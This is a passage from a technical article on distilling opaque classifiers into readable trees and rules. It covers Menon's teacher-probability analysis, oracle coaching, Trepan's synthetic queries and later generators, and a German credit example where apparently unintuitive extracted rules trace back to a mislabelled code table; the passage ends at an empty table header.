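*p* × (loss if the patient is ill) + (1 − *p*) × (loss if the patient is healthy)

Menon and colleagues first considered an ideal teacher that knows the true probabilities. The average loss on the training examples is then correct in expectation with either method, but it varies less from sample to sample with the teacher's probabilities. Suppose 100 patients each have a 30% risk of illness, and a student calls them all healthy. Its true error rate is 30%. If the student is judged on the recorded diagnoses, the observed error rate has a standard deviation of

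√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points

so it could easily come out at 25% or 35%. With the teacher's probabilities it is exactly 30% every time. A tree program that compares two possible questions would then be less likely to choose the worse one by luck. When patients differ in risk, some variation remains, because each sample contains different patients.

Menon and colleagues trained a linear student on between 5 and 500 simulated examples with 10 features. Training on the true probabilities instead of the recorded labels noticeably improved its accuracy when there were few examples, and the advantage shrank as the number grew. In a related simulation, the gains were larger when the two classes overlapped more. Both results fit the explanation, since recorded labels are a less reliable guide when samples are small or classes overlap.

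Real teachers don't know the true probabilities. Menon and colleagues proved that, for a student with *N* training examples, the expected squared gap between the average loss it sees and its true expected loss is at most

*V*/*N* + *C* × *D*<sup>2</sup>

Here *V* is the variance of the loss computed from the teacher's probabilities, *D* is the average distance between those probabilities and the true ones, and *C* is a constant. More examples shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged. A student can therefore train on millions of cases labelled by the teacher and still reproduce the teacher's systematic errors, as in the large leaf.

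The most accurate teacher isn't always the best one. Menon and colleagues built simulated teachers that gave the same answers but distorted the probabilities to different degrees, and the student did best when the probabilities were undistorted. In another experiment, teacher trees of various depths taught a student tree of depth 4 on data laid out like a checkerboard, and the best student came from a teacher of depth 6. Deeper teachers could represent the pattern more closely, but their probabilities varied too much from one training set to another.

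*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out that the lower variance follows from a standard identity in probability, and objects that this doesn't explain why the student becomes more accurate. Menon and colleagues prove an upper bound on the student's expected loss that gets tighter as the variance falls. But a tighter bound doesn't guarantee a lower loss, and they acknowledge that their bound for imperfect teachers may be loose, so the experiments are better evidence that the student improves.

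More recent work supports the emphasis on good probabilities. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) reports that teachers closer to the true probabilities produced more accurate students, whose accuracy also fluctuated less towards the end of training. C4.5 Rule-PANE passes only the winning class to the rule learner. Votes of 6 to 5 and 11 to 0 produce the same label, and a patient with a 30% risk is labelled "healthy". The method can therefore lose some of the benefit that Menon and colleagues describe.

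Their proof also assumes that teacher and student learn from different patients, but C4.5 Rule-PANE uses the same patients for both. Cross-fitting, a remedy from 2021, divides the patients into groups and labels each group with a teacher trained on the others. A hospital could split its records into five parts and train five ensembles, each on four parts, to label the remaining one. The rules are then less likely to reflect labels that a teacher has memorised.

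### When the records themselves are biased

How well a teacher ensemble can correct wrong diagnoses depends on how the errors arise. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, whatever the true diagnosis, patients with a 90% chance of illness are recorded as ill 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. An ensemble that learns this pattern still gives the right answer for these patients, "ill", and relabelling removes the flipped labels.

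Suppose doctors miss 40% of the patients who have a disease but never diagnose it in a healthy person. In a group where 70% are ill, only 42% have the diagnosis on record. An ensemble that reproduces this pattern will label the whole group healthy. Relabelling then changes the correct diagnoses to wrong ones and leaves the missed cases uncorrected.

Menon and colleagues describe how to correct for known error rates in such cases. In this example, dividing 42% by the 60% of cases that doctors catch gives the true 70%. But the correction requires knowing the 60%, which the ensemble can't estimate from the biased records alone.

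Averaging more predictions doesn't correct errors learned from the medical records either. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) shows that, in linear regression, averaging *k* random answers from a teacher reduces the variance of the student's predictions in proportion to 1/*k*. The average approaches the teacher's mean answer, which can be wrong. Similarly, averaging 1,000 networks trained on records with missed diagnoses would produce more consistent labels that repeat the same errors.

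### Oracle coaching

Sometimes the patients who need a prediction are already known when the rules are being built, as when a clinic has a month's test results waiting. Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues (2012) used this in a method they called oracle coaching. An opaque model, the oracle, first predicts labels for the waiting cases. A tree or rule learner then trains on those cases with the predicted labels, with or without the original training data. The rules are tailored to the patients they will classify, so the clinic may need to build new ones for the next batch.

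Johansson and colleagues tested the method on 30 datasets, with random forests and bagged networks as the oracles and trees and rule lists as the transparent models. Coaching significantly improved accuracy over training on the original data alone. The results were significantly better still when the learner received the original data as well as the oracle's labels. They also found that making the oracle more accurate was a more promising way to improve the transparent models than making them imitate it more closely.

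Johansson, Sonstrod and Konig (2014) later applied coaching to regression in *Accurate and interpretable regression trees using oracle coaching*. They used neural networks and random forests as oracles on 32 datasets, and coaching again gave significantly better predictions. They also tested plain relabelling, which does not need the cases awaiting prediction. One version replaced the recorded numbers with the oracle's predictions, and another kept the original data and added a relabelled copy. Each version produced trees that were significantly more accurate, more compact, or both.

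If relabelling removes noise, we would also expect smaller trees. Two patients with nearly identical features may have recorded blood-sugar levels of 5 and 9, and a tree program may add questions to separate them. If the oracle predicts about 7 for both, those extra questions are unnecessary.

### Rules that inherit the model's mistakes

If a clinic wants rules that serve as a good, readable predictor, every mistake they inherit from the ensemble makes them less useful. But if the clinic keeps using the ensemble and wants to check what it has learned, the rules have to include those mistakes. In the example of the six patients with a rare illness, rules learned from the original records might include a correct rule for that illness. A doctor who took them for a description of the ensemble would wrongly conclude that it recognises the illness. Rules learned from the ensemble's labels would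 classify the six patients as healthy, and a doctor who knows the illness could notice the error.

Several of the measures that improve predictions therefore make a check less reliable. Adding the original labels, which worked best in the 2012 coaching experiments, means the rules can differ from the oracle where the oracle is wrong. Cross-fitting uses several ensembles to label the patients, and the clinic may use none of them. For a check, all the labels should come from the exact model in use.

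Extracted rules can fail to reproduce some of the model's mistakes. With some settings, the rules that Zhou, Jiang and Chen (2003) extracted from an ensemble predicted better than the ensemble did. The rule learner may have ignored small groups of cases, or been unable to match the shape of the ensemble's decision boundary.

Error rates alone aren't enough to work out how many of the ensemble's mistakes the tree repeats. In the breast-cancer results of Onaci and colleagues, the relabelled tree was wrong on 5.11% of test cases and the ensemble on 3.31%. They disagreed on 8.42% of cases if none of their errors coincided, but on only 1.80% if the tree repeated every one of the ensemble's errors. Counting the repeated mistakes would require comparing their answers on the cases the ensemble got wrong.

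## Trepan: questioning a network with synthetic examples

Relabelling adds no new records, so a tree learner still runs short of examples as it splits them into smaller groups. Zhou and Jiang invented extra patients for the ensemble to label, but only before the rule learner started. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes Trepan (short for "trees parroting networks"), an algorithm that invents cases separately for each part of the tree as the tree grows.

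Trepan is a pedagogical method, so it also works on ensembles and other opaque classifiers. Learning theorists call each request for a label a membership query, and some methods for extracting automata use such queries too. Craven's thesis, from the same year, contains a more elaborate version of the algorithm.

### Which leaf to split next

Trepan first relabels the training examples with the network's answers and starts with a tree that is a single leaf. An ordinary tree program usually finishes one branch before starting the next, and with a fixed set of examples the order makes little difference. Trepan has a limit on the size of the tree, so it tries to spend its questions where they will raise fidelity most. For each leaf *N* it calculates

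*f*(*N*) = reach(*N*) × (1 − fidelity(*N*))

Here reach(*N*) is the share of all cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity(*N*) is the share of those for which the leaf and the network give the same classification. The product is the share of all cases that the tree and the network classify differently because of this leaf, and the most fidelity that splitting it could add. Trepan splits the leaf with the highest value, which is called best-first growth.

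Suppose a network predicts heart disease, and the hospital has records for 300 patients. The first question in the tree is whether blood pressure, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is above 0.4. For patients above 0.4, the second question is whether they have blood pressure below 0.6, chest pain, or both. The tree has three leaves so far.

| Leaf | Reach | Fidelity | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure 0.4 or lower | 40% | 95% | 0.02 |
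| Above 0.4, second answer "yes" | 40% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Above 0.4, second answer "no" | 20% | 90% | 0.02 |

Trepan next splits the middle leaf, which about 120 of the 300 patients reach. The original version of Trepan requires at least 1,000 cases before it chooses a question, so it generates about 880 synthetic ones. In the thesis experiments, the minimum was 10,000.

### Inventing patients who reach the leaf

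Each invented patient must satisfy the conditions on the path to the leaf. Trepan estimates how each feature is distributed in the training data, ignoring the other features, and draws values from those distributions. For a feature with a few categories, it uses their frequencies. For a continuous feature, it in effect picks the value of a random training example and adds Gaussian noise. In the thesis, the noise has a standard deviation of 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of examples, so the estimate is smoother when there are fewer examples.

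Craven works through an example with the same two conditions as the middle leaf. In it, blood pressure is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all patients have chest pain.

1. Trepan applies the first condition, which leaves blood pressure spread evenly between 0.4 and 1.
2. To satisfy the second question, it has to make one of the two options true. Blood pressure is now below 0.6 with probability 1/3, and chest pain has probability 1/2. Trepan picks between them in proportion to those numbers, so it picks low blood pressure with probability 2/5 and chest pain with probability 3/5.
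3. Suppose it picks chest pain. The invented patient has chest pain, and Trepan draws a blood pressure between 0.4 and 1, say 0.65.
4. It draws every other feature from that feature's own distribution, and the network labels the result.

Trepan's shortcut wastes no draws, but it produces too many patients who satisfy both options. The result is therefore not quite the joint distribution of the features given the constraints, although Craven describes it that way. In this example, both options hold for 2/5 × 1/2 + 3/5 × 1/3 = 40% of the invented patients. The figure would be 25% if Trepan instead drew patients with blood pressure above 0.4 and discarded those who failed the second question.

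Drawing each feature separately also ignores the connections between features. For example, if some patients in the training data are men and some are pregnant, Trepan will generate some pregnant men. The thesis version reduces this problem by re-estimating the distributions inside the tree. Once a question has separated men from women, the training examples in the men's branch include no pregnancies, so the patients generated there won't either.

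Local estimates rest on fewer examples, however, so Trepan uses them only if they differ significantly from those of the nearest ancestor that has its own. It compares the features one at a time, with a chi-squared test for categorical features and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous ones, and adopts the local distributions if at least one feature differs significantly. Because every test adds another chance of an accidental difference, each of ten tests has to reach a significance level of 0.01 to keep the overall level at 0.10.

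### Choosing an M-of-N question

With 1,000 labelled cases at the leaf, Trepan searches for the question with the highest information gain, meaning the one that most reduces uncertainty about the network's prediction. Suppose that, for patients at this leaf, the network predicts disease exactly when at least two of three other findings, A, B and C, are present, and that each finding occurs independently in half the patients. The network then predicts disease for half the patients, so the uncertainty is 1 bit.

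The best question about a single finding, such as "A?", gains 0.19 bits. Trepan extends it by adding a condition and either keeping M or raising it by one. This gives "1 of {A, B}" and "2 of {A, B}", which each gain 0.31 bits. Adding C to "1 of {A, B}" and raising M to 2 gives "2 of {A, B, C}", which gains the full 1 bit. A tree with one finding per question would need five questions to represent the same rule.

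The 1996 algorithm kept only the best candidate at each step, while the thesis version keeps the best two (beam search with a width of two), so it doesn't have to choose arbitrarily between candidates with equal gains, such as "1 of {A, B}" and "2 of {A, B}" here. Trepan also rejects an extension that doesn't significantly change how the cases divide, and afterwards tries deleting conditions that add nothing. It never uses a feature in two M-of-N questions on the same path, because inventing patients who satisfy both could become a very hard logic problem.

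In the example, the new question leaves two groups on which the network's answers are unanimous. Trepan makes a group a permanent leaf once it has seen enough unanimous answers to be confident that nearly all further cases would get the same one. If "nearly all" means 95% and the significance level is 5%, the formula in the thesis is

1.645<sup>2</sup> × 0.95 / 0.05 ≈ 51.4

so 52 unanimous answers are enough. Other groups go back in the queue until the tree reaches its size limit.

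### Accuracy, fidelity and size

Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on four two-class tasks, allowing at most 15 questions per tree. They measured fidelity on real test cases that Trepan had not used. In the table, "conditions" counts each condition in an M-of-N question separately.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Questions (C4.5 / Trepan) | Conditions (C4.5 / Trepan) |
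|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 | 17.5 / 20.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 | 11.2 / 23.8 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 | 155.0 / 36.0 |
| Party of members of Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 | 20.1 / 20.8 |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, and the differences were significant except on promoters. Trepan's trees were also more accurate than those of ID2-of-3, a program that learns M-of-N trees directly from the data, so the advantage doesn't come entirely from the M-of-N questions.

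For someone checking a network, it matters more whether the trees repeated its mistakes. With two classes, this can be calculated from the table. On promoters, the network was wrong on 9.4% of cases and the tree on 12.4%, a total of 21.8%. They disagreed on 14.3% of cases, and in each of those exactly one of them was wrong. Subtracting these leaves 7.5%, which counts every shared mistake twice, so both were wrong on about 3.75% of cases. The tree therefore repeated only 40% of the network's errors, although it matched about 90% of its correct answers. The same calculation gives 58% for protein-coding DNA, 83% for Congress and 90% for heart disease. A doctor reading the heart-disease tree would have a good chance of seeing what the network gets wrong, but a biologist reading the promoter tree would not.

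With 10,000 cases per question and up to 31 questions, Craven raised fidelity on promoters to 89.1% and the share of repeated errors to about 59%. But those trees averaged 105.5 conditions, compared with 7 for C4.5. He explains that the promoter networks gave significant weight to many of the 57 DNA positions, which no small tree can reproduce.

The thesis adds two harder tasks: predicting which syllables of English words carry stress, and diagnosing faults in telephone lines. On the stress task, Trepan's trees reached 83.9% accuracy, compared with 85.3% for an improved ID2-of-3. Craven attributes this largely to the size limit. On the telephone task, he extracted trees from ensembles of 20 networks, and they were again more accurate than trees learned from the data (63.3% against about 60.5%).

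Craven also removed parts of the algorithm one at a time. Using only single-feature questions usually lowered fidelity for a given number of questions. On promoters, a single M-of-N question did better than much larger trees without any. Growing the tree best-first rather than a level at a time made almost no difference, and the same was true of using local distributions.

Fidelity figures can be misleading because they count every disagreement equally. Craven applied Trepan to a network that another team had trained to control elevators in a simulated ten-storey building. A tree with only four questions chose the same action as the network about 90% of the time. Nearly all the disagreements occurred when the network rated stopping and continuing about equally, so either action would have been acceptable.

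### Impossible inputs

Inventing cases is risky because a network isn't trained on combinations of features that never occur. Its outputs for these combinations are side effects of how it learned to classify real cases. If a tree is limited to a few questions, they may describe these side effects rather than how the network classifies real cases.

Suppose three laboratory tests measure the same thing, so in real patients they are either all positive or all negative. Each result occurs half the time, and half the patients are over 60, regardless of their results. When the tests agree, the network predicts disease only for patients over 60, and for all of them. When the tests disagree, which never occurred in training, it happens to predict disease exactly when test 1 is positive. One tree with a single question predicts disease for patients over 60, and another predicts disease if test 1 is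 positive.

If an extraction method draws each feature separately, the three tests agree in only a quarter of the invented patients. The age tree matches the network on all of that quarter and half of the rest, or 62.5% of the patients. The test-1 tree matches it on half of that quarter and all of the rest, or 87.5%.

| Source of the cases | Fidelity of age tree | Fidelity of test-1 tree |
|---|---|---|
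| Real patients | 100% | 50% |
| Features drawn separately | 62.5% | 87.5% |

A method that uses only invented patients would choose the test-1 tree, and a doctor reading it would conclude that the network ignores age, even though only age matters for real patients. Including some real patients may not prevent this. With 300 real and 700 invented patients, the test-1 tree still scores higher, by 76.25% to 73.75%. Requiring 10,000 cases instead of 1,000 would widen its lead, because the 300 real patients would make up only 3% of the total.

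Something similar happened with the telephone ensembles, whose input features depend on one another in many known ways. Trepan's fidelity was 89.3% with invented cases, but rose above 95% when Craven used only relabelled training examples. The invented cases helped on heart disease, promoters and word stress, and made little difference on the other two tasks.

Craven also tried drawing every feature uniformly from its range, regardless of how common each value is. Fidelity fell considerably on heart disease and word stress, and most of all on the telephone data. He discovered these problems because he measured fidelity on real test cases. The test-1 tree in the example would score 50% on real patients but 87.5% on newly invented ones, so testing only on invented patients would hide the problem.

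A hospital might want to know how its network handles unusual inputs, such as a mistyped result or patients from a new clinic who are unlike those in its records. Craven accepts that uniform sampling is reasonable for anyone who wants similar fidelity across all possible inputs. Fidelity also doesn't always fall when the distribution changes. Craven extracted the elevator tree using only downward traffic, and its fidelity rose from 89.4% on that traffic to 91.9% with heavy upward traffic added.

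### Other ways to choose the queries

Several researchers have tried to place invented cases where they are more useful or more realistic. Domingos published one such method, CMM, in 1997, aiming to keep most of an ensemble's extra accuracy in a model that people could read. CMM starts with an ensemble of rule sets and spreads invented cases evenly within the region that each rule covers. The number of cases in each region is proportional to the number of training examples the rule covers. The ensemble labels the cases, and a rule learner turns them into a single rule set. Tests on 26 datasets showed an improvement over learning one rule set directly.

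Another approach is to concentrate queries near the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. Suppose blood pressure is scaled from 0 to 1, and a model predicts disease above some threshold between 0.4 and 0.5. Spacing 100 queries evenly across the whole range locates the threshold to within about 0.01, while spacing them evenly between 0.4 and 0.5 locates it to within about 0.001.

Martens, Baesens and Van Gestel (2009) used this idea in ALBA, a method for support vector machines. The boundary of such a machine depends only on the support vectors, which are training examples that usually lie close to it. ALBA creates extra cases near the support vectors and has the machine label them. In tests on several public datasets, the extra cases made the resulting rules more accurate and easier to understand. ALBA has to read the support vectors from inside the model, so it isn't purely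 pedagogical.

In *Active learning-based pedagogical rule extraction* (2015), Enric Junqué de Fortuny and David Martens removed this restriction. Their method, ALPA, finds training examples that the model classifies with low confidence, such as a probability near 50%, and creates new cases around them. It works with any kind of model that outputs scores as well as classes. On 25 datasets, with networks, support vector machines and random forests, its rules had significantly higher accuracy and fidelity than those of ordinary rule learners.

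In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) kept Trepan's idea of inventing cases for each node but drew them from a more realistic distribution. They modelled the training data as a mixture of groups, each with its own bell curve for every feature. One group might resemble young adults and another elderly patients. If the path to a node requires an age above 70, nearly all the invented cases come from the elderly group, so their blood pressures are typical of that group too. Features are still independent within each group, so some impossible combinations remain.

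The method directly draws cases that meet the conditions on the path to a node. Older "born-again" trees draw from the whole distribution and discard cases that don't reach the node, which wastes most draws deep in a tree. If one case in 128 reaches a node, collecting 1,000 takes about 128,000 draws. On held-out data, Bastani and colleagues' trees had higher fidelity than CART's in all 12 of their comparisons, though the margin varied. For random forests, the trees' F1 score, which accounts for both missed positives and false alarms, was 0.900 against CART's 0.818 on prostate cancer, but 0.970 against 0.967 on skin diseases.

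Their trees were also more stable than born-again trees. When they extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model with 2,000 invented cases per node, pairs of trees shared 52% of their questions on average, compared with 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000 cases, the figures were 67% and 25%. Stability matters to a doctor, who would otherwise read a different account of the same model after every run.

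Bastani and colleagues proved that, with enough invented cases, the extracted tree gets arbitrarily close to the tree that the same greedy procedure would build from unlimited data drawn from the estimated mixture. More invented cases reduce the role of chance in choosing the tree's questions, but they can't correct a mixture that misrepresents the patients.

### The generators under equal conditions

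In *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models*, Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm (2021) tested these methods' ways of generating synthetic examples in a common framework called PRELIM. Most of the methods had hardly been compared with one another before. The researchers used 30 datasets with continuous features and two classes, and trained on either 100 or 400 real examples. A random forest or a boosted model labelled the synthetic examples, and a tree or rule learner trained on these and the original data.

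Arzamasov and colleagues also controlled the size of the trees, which many earlier studies had not done. When the trees could grow large, nearly every generator improved on a baseline tree trained only on the real examples. The baseline became stronger when the researchers limited the trees to eight leaves or tuned their size. With 400 real examples, several generators then tended to make the trees worse, including uniform sampling, CMM's regions, ALPA's boundary cases and Trepan's feature-by-feature distributions.

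Four generators gave consistent improvements. All four make small changes to real cases, so they preserve most of the connections between features. Multidimensional kernel density estimation, for example, adds a little noise to all the features of a real case, while SMOTE creates cases between a real one and one of its neighbours. Kernel density estimation narrowed the accuracy gap between the trees and the opaque model by 20–60%. When a random forest supplied the labels and there were 400 real examples, size-tuned trees beat the baseline in 479 of 750 comparisons and lost in 207.

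The generator matters so much partly because nearly all the training data is invented. Tree learners received 100,000 cases, of which only 400 (0.4%) were real, so the tree fits whatever distribution the generator produces. Arzamasov and colleagues also had the opaque model label real cases that had no labels. They used at most about 10,000 of these, but the resulting models tended to be more accurate than those trained on the far larger invented samples. A hospital with thousands of undiagnosed patients on file should probably have its model label their records before generating synthetic ones.

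The study tested Trepan's and ALPA's generators with ordinary trees and drew all the cases in advance, so it doesn't show how good either is as a complete method. Eight leaves share 100,000 cases, an average of 12,500 each, so Trepan's guaranteed minimum number of cases at every node would have offered little advantage. The researchers also focused mainly on accuracy, although they report that the same four generators did better than the others on fidelity too.

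### Queries without any original data

*Smoothing the Black-Box* (Jiménez and Pujol, 2026) studies the case where an auditor can query a model but has no access to its training data, and the model returns only a class. For each invented input, the method records the distance to the nearest input with the opposite label, with a sign for the class, instead of just +1 or −1. It estimates this distance by querying a cloud of points around the input. A point at distance 0.4 from the boundary then gets a very different target from one at 0.01, even if both belong to the same class.

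Jiménez and Pujol trained neural networks and boosted trees to copy other models on six datasets, three of them artificial. With a million synthetic inputs, training on signed distances instead of ordinary labels reduced the neural copies' classification errors by 7–17% but increased their disagreements with the original model by 4–8%. For boosted trees, disagreements rose by 60% and accuracy hardly changed. Raising the distances to a power controls the smoothing, and with the best power, the neural copies improved on both measures. The boosted trees still lost fidelity, so the technique looks unpromising for extracting readable trees, which they didn't attempt.

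Smoothing also removes irregularities that an auditor may be looking for. Suppose a model wrongly classifies patients as healthy in a small pocket with a radius of 0.02. A copy that ignores the pocket is off by 2 at every point in it when trained on ordinary labels. If the copy is trained on signed distances instead, ignoring the pocket adds very little error, because no target there is further than 0.02 from zero. Jiménez and Pujol present this smoothing as an advantage, since such irregularities are often overfitting. They also measured fidelity on uniformly drawn inputs and accuracy on real ones, so their fidelity figures don't show how often a copy would agree with the model about real patients.

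*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) directly compares real and random inputs. Its method starts with a population of rule sets and repeatedly combines and alters them, favouring those that best match a network's answers. Adding a preference for short rule sets cut the average number of conditions from 39–197 to 1.5–14, depending on the dataset, and reduced accuracy on ordinary test cases by no more than one percentage point.

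Another experiment replaced the real inputs with the same number of random ones, drawing each feature uniformly from its original range. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test cases. The first column gives the percentage of the data, excluding extreme values, from which these cases came.

| Dataset | Rules from real inputs | Rules from random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, middle 80% | 94.7% | 92.7% |
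| Breast cancer, middle 90% | 93.8% | 88.3% |
| Breast cancer, middle 95% | 89.9% | 82.4% |
| Heart disease, middle 80% | 90.0% | 83.5% |
| Heart disease, middle 90% | 87.6% | 83.3% |
| Heart disease, middle 95% | 88.6% | 84.9% |

Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network is unreliable where it had little training data, and that random inputs make the rules copy its behaviour there. They regard the lower accuracy as acceptable when no records are available. The accuracy figures don't directly show how well either set of rules matches the network on patients. But a rule set with only a few conditions has to leave out most of the network's behaviour, and random inputs don't favour keeping the part that affects patients. An auditor without records could ask the network's owner for even a few hundred unlabelled ones and measure the rules' fidelity on those.

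## German credit data: extracted rules that contradicted lenders' expectations

Basel II, the 2004 international agreement on bank capital, let banks estimate borrowers' probability of default with their own rating systems, subject to supervisors' review. Martens and colleagues argued that these systems therefore had to be easy to understand, which counted against neural networks and support vector machines. They proposed using rules extracted from these models instead. When they tried this on German loan data, some of the results looked wrong to them.

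Basel III has since replaced Basel II, but banks can still use internal ratings and supervisors still examine them. Szepannek and Lübke (2023), in *How much do we see*, quote 2017 guidelines from the European Banking Authority, which say that banks may not choose risk factors on statistical grounds alone and should also ask business experts whether each factor makes sense. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires documentation and human oversight for them. These rules don't prohibit opaque models, but a bank that uses one needs some way to show experts what the model has learned.

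### The loans and the rules

The German credit data describe 1,000 loans from a large bank in southern Germany, made between 1973 and 1975. Borrowers repaid 700 of them as agreed and failed to do so on the other 300. There are 20 features, including the length of the loan, the borrower's age and the balance of their checking account. Bad loans are heavily overrepresented. *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* (Szepannek and Lübke, 2021) reports that the original sources put their real share at around 5%.

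Martens and colleagues trained a support vector machine on these data and relabelled the loans with its predictions. They then ran RIPPER, a program that learns one rule at a time and sets aside the cases each rule covers. It classed an applicant as bad if any of these descriptions applied:

1. The checking account is below 0 DM (Deutschmarks) and the applicant rents their home.
2. The checking account is below 0 DM, the applicant's main property is "car or other", and they have lived at their present address for at most 3 years.
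3. The checking account is below 0 DM and the loan runs for at least 30 months.
4. The applicant has taken no credits before, or has duly repaid all of them.
5. The checking account is between 0 and 200 DM, the applicant is 28 or younger, and the loan is for a new car.

Each of the five rules classifies applicants as bad, and applicants who match none of them are classified as good. Martens and colleagues called the fourth rule "rather unintuitive", since it classifies people as bad for having repaid their debts. Because all five rules give the same answer, their order makes no difference, and the fourth rule applies to everyone with this credit history, although Martens and colleagues presented it as applying only to applicants the earlier rules had not caught.

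They also extracted a tree with Trepan and found its third question similarly odd. They probably meant "2 of {critical account, credit amount below 5,000 DM}", under which a "critical account" matters only for small loans. They did not report the fidelity or accuracy of either result on these data.

### Rules as decision tables

Martens and colleagues also turned the five rules into a decision table, which lists combinations of conditions and the answer for each. The account balance has three relevant ranges and the other seven conditions are yes/no, so there are 3 × 2<sup>7</sup> = 384 combinations. Merging those that differ only in irrelevant conditions leaves ten. A loan officer can find the combination that fits an applicant without reading through the rules, and people in a user study worked faster with such tables.

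Baesens, Setiono, Mues and Vanthienen combined rule extraction with decision tables for credit risk in a 2003 article. The conference version, *Building Credit-Risk Evaluation Expert Systems Using Neural Network Rule Extraction*, compared four extraction methods on three real credit datasets. Each dataset had one version with continuous features and another with the values grouped into ranges. Trepan, Neurorule and Neurolinear produced very short rule sets or trees that predicted well. But the German example shows that short, accurate rules can still be unacceptable to a lender.

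### Monotonicity

Martens and colleagues call a model justifiable if it agrees with existing domain knowledge. The form of this requirement that researchers have studied most is monotonicity. Arrange each feature so that higher values should make an applicant safer, and write *f*(*x*) = 1 if the model classes applicant *x* as good and 0 if it classes them as bad. The model is monotone if, for every two applicants *x* and *x*′,

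*x* ≤ *x*′ in every feature implies *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′)

For example, if two applicants differ only in income, a monotone model can't accept the one who earns less and reject the one who earns more. Applicants can be compared this way only if they match on features with no natural order, such as the purpose of the loan.

For a linear formula, it is enough to check the signs. Martens and colleagues show a credit rule set from another extraction method, Re-RX, which accepts certain applicants if

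savings + 1.11 × income − 38,249.74 × insurance − 0.46 × debt

is above a threshold. The signs for savings, income and debt are what a lender would expect, though a lender might ask why insurance counts against the applicant. For joint applicants, the threshold is −1,939,300 if they own real estate and −1,638,720 if they don't. Owning real estate therefore makes approval easier, which is also what a lender would expect.

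If a tree splits on one feature at a time, comparing every "bad" leaf with every "good" leaf shows whether it is monotone. Each comparison is between the safest applicant who could reach the bad leaf and the riskiest who could reach the good one. The tree is monotone unless, in some pair, the rejected applicant is at least as safe as the accepted one on every feature.

One such pair of applicants is enough to show that an opaque model isn't monotone, but failing to find one among a million pairs doesn't prove that it is. Averages can hide violations too. In 2023, Szepannek and Lübke trained a random forest on a corrected version of the German data and plotted its average predicted risk against the length of the loan. The risk rose up to about 45 months and then levelled off, which seems reasonable. But the curve accounted for less than 8% of the variation in the forest's predictions, and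 a plot that combined loan length with account status accounted for only 30%. For some applicants, the predicted risk could therefore fall as the loan gets longer.

The credit-history rule fails the test. If two applicants differ only in credit history and none of the other four rules applies to either, the rules reject the one who has repaid all earlier credits and accept the one with the entry "delay in paying off in the past". Martens and colleagues warned that such violations can restrict or even prohibit the use of a model. They pointed to algorithms that enforce monotonicity during training, which would have prevented this rule.

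### The corrected code table

In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping published a corrected version of the data. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), the widely used older version has "severe errors in the coding information". Szepannek and Lübke counted 11 features, out of 20, that needed correction.

The loan file records categories as codes, which a separate table explains. WU Vienna's *Description of the German credit dataset* reproduces the old English version of this table. The University of Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen* contains the original German version and also gives each category's share of the good and bad loans. The last two columns below are calculated from those shares.

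| Code | Old English label | Original German label, translated | Loans | Went bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No credits taken, or all duly repaid | Slow to repay in the past | 40 | 62.5% |
| 1 | All credits at this bank duly repaid | Critical account, or other credits elsewhere | 49 | 57.1% |
| 2 | Existing credits duly repaid so far | No credits so far, or all repaid | 530 | 31.9% |
| 3 | Delay in paying off in the past | Existing credits at this bank in good order | 88 | 31.8% |
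| 4 | Critical account, or other credits elsewhere | Earlier credits at this bank repaid without problems | 293 | 17.1% |

The rule that seemed to penalize reliable borrowers applies to the 40 people with code 0, who had been slow to repay earlier loans. Of these, 25 failed to repay the new loan. People who really had no earlier credits, or had repaid them all, have code 2, and the rule doesn't apply to them.

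The Hamburg document adds that the codes are scores based on the judgment of experienced loan officers. The share of bad loans falls as the score rises, with codes 2 and 3 practically equal, so the data on credit history match the lenders' expectations. The violation of monotonicity also disappears, though every prediction stays the same. The rejected applicant in the earlier example has code 0 and was slow to repay, while the accepted one has code 3 and existing credits in good order.

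The Trepan question probably has the same explanation. A tree that predicted good credit from a "critical account" would look wrong, but borrowers with that label (code 4) were the bank's most reliable customers.

These sources don't discuss the 2008 rules, so the explanation is an inference from the two code tables and assumes that the digits mean the same thing in both. WU Vienna's table uses codes such as A30 and A34, but SAS's *Variable Layout for SAMPSIO.DMAGECR (German Credit Data Set)* attaches the same old labels to the plain digits 0 to 4. The loan purposes also fit, because the old table marks purpose 7 with "does not exist?" and the German table shows no loans with code 7. Szepannek and Lübke confirm that the old credit-history labels were wrong. The scorecard they built from the corrected data subtracts 32 points for past delays or a critical account and adds 18 for credits repaid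 at the same bank.

A monotonicity constraint based on the old labels would have made the model worse by preventing it from rejecting a slow payer while accepting an otherwise identical borrower whose credits were in good order. In the cost table supplied with the data, accepting a bad borrower costs 5 and rejecting a good one costs 1. Accepting all 40 slow payers in the sample would cost 125, and rejecting them all would cost 15.

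However, the advantage depends on the oversampling. If only 5% of all the bank's loans went bad, the rate among slow payers would be about 17% instead of 62.5%. Accepting and rejecting them would then cost about the same. Slow payers would still be the riskiest group, but the bank would have little reason to turn all of them away.

### The rules that looked reasonable

The same comparison changes the meaning of the other four rules, which Martens and colleagues had not singled out as odd.

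| Condition as published | Meaning in the original table |
|---|---|
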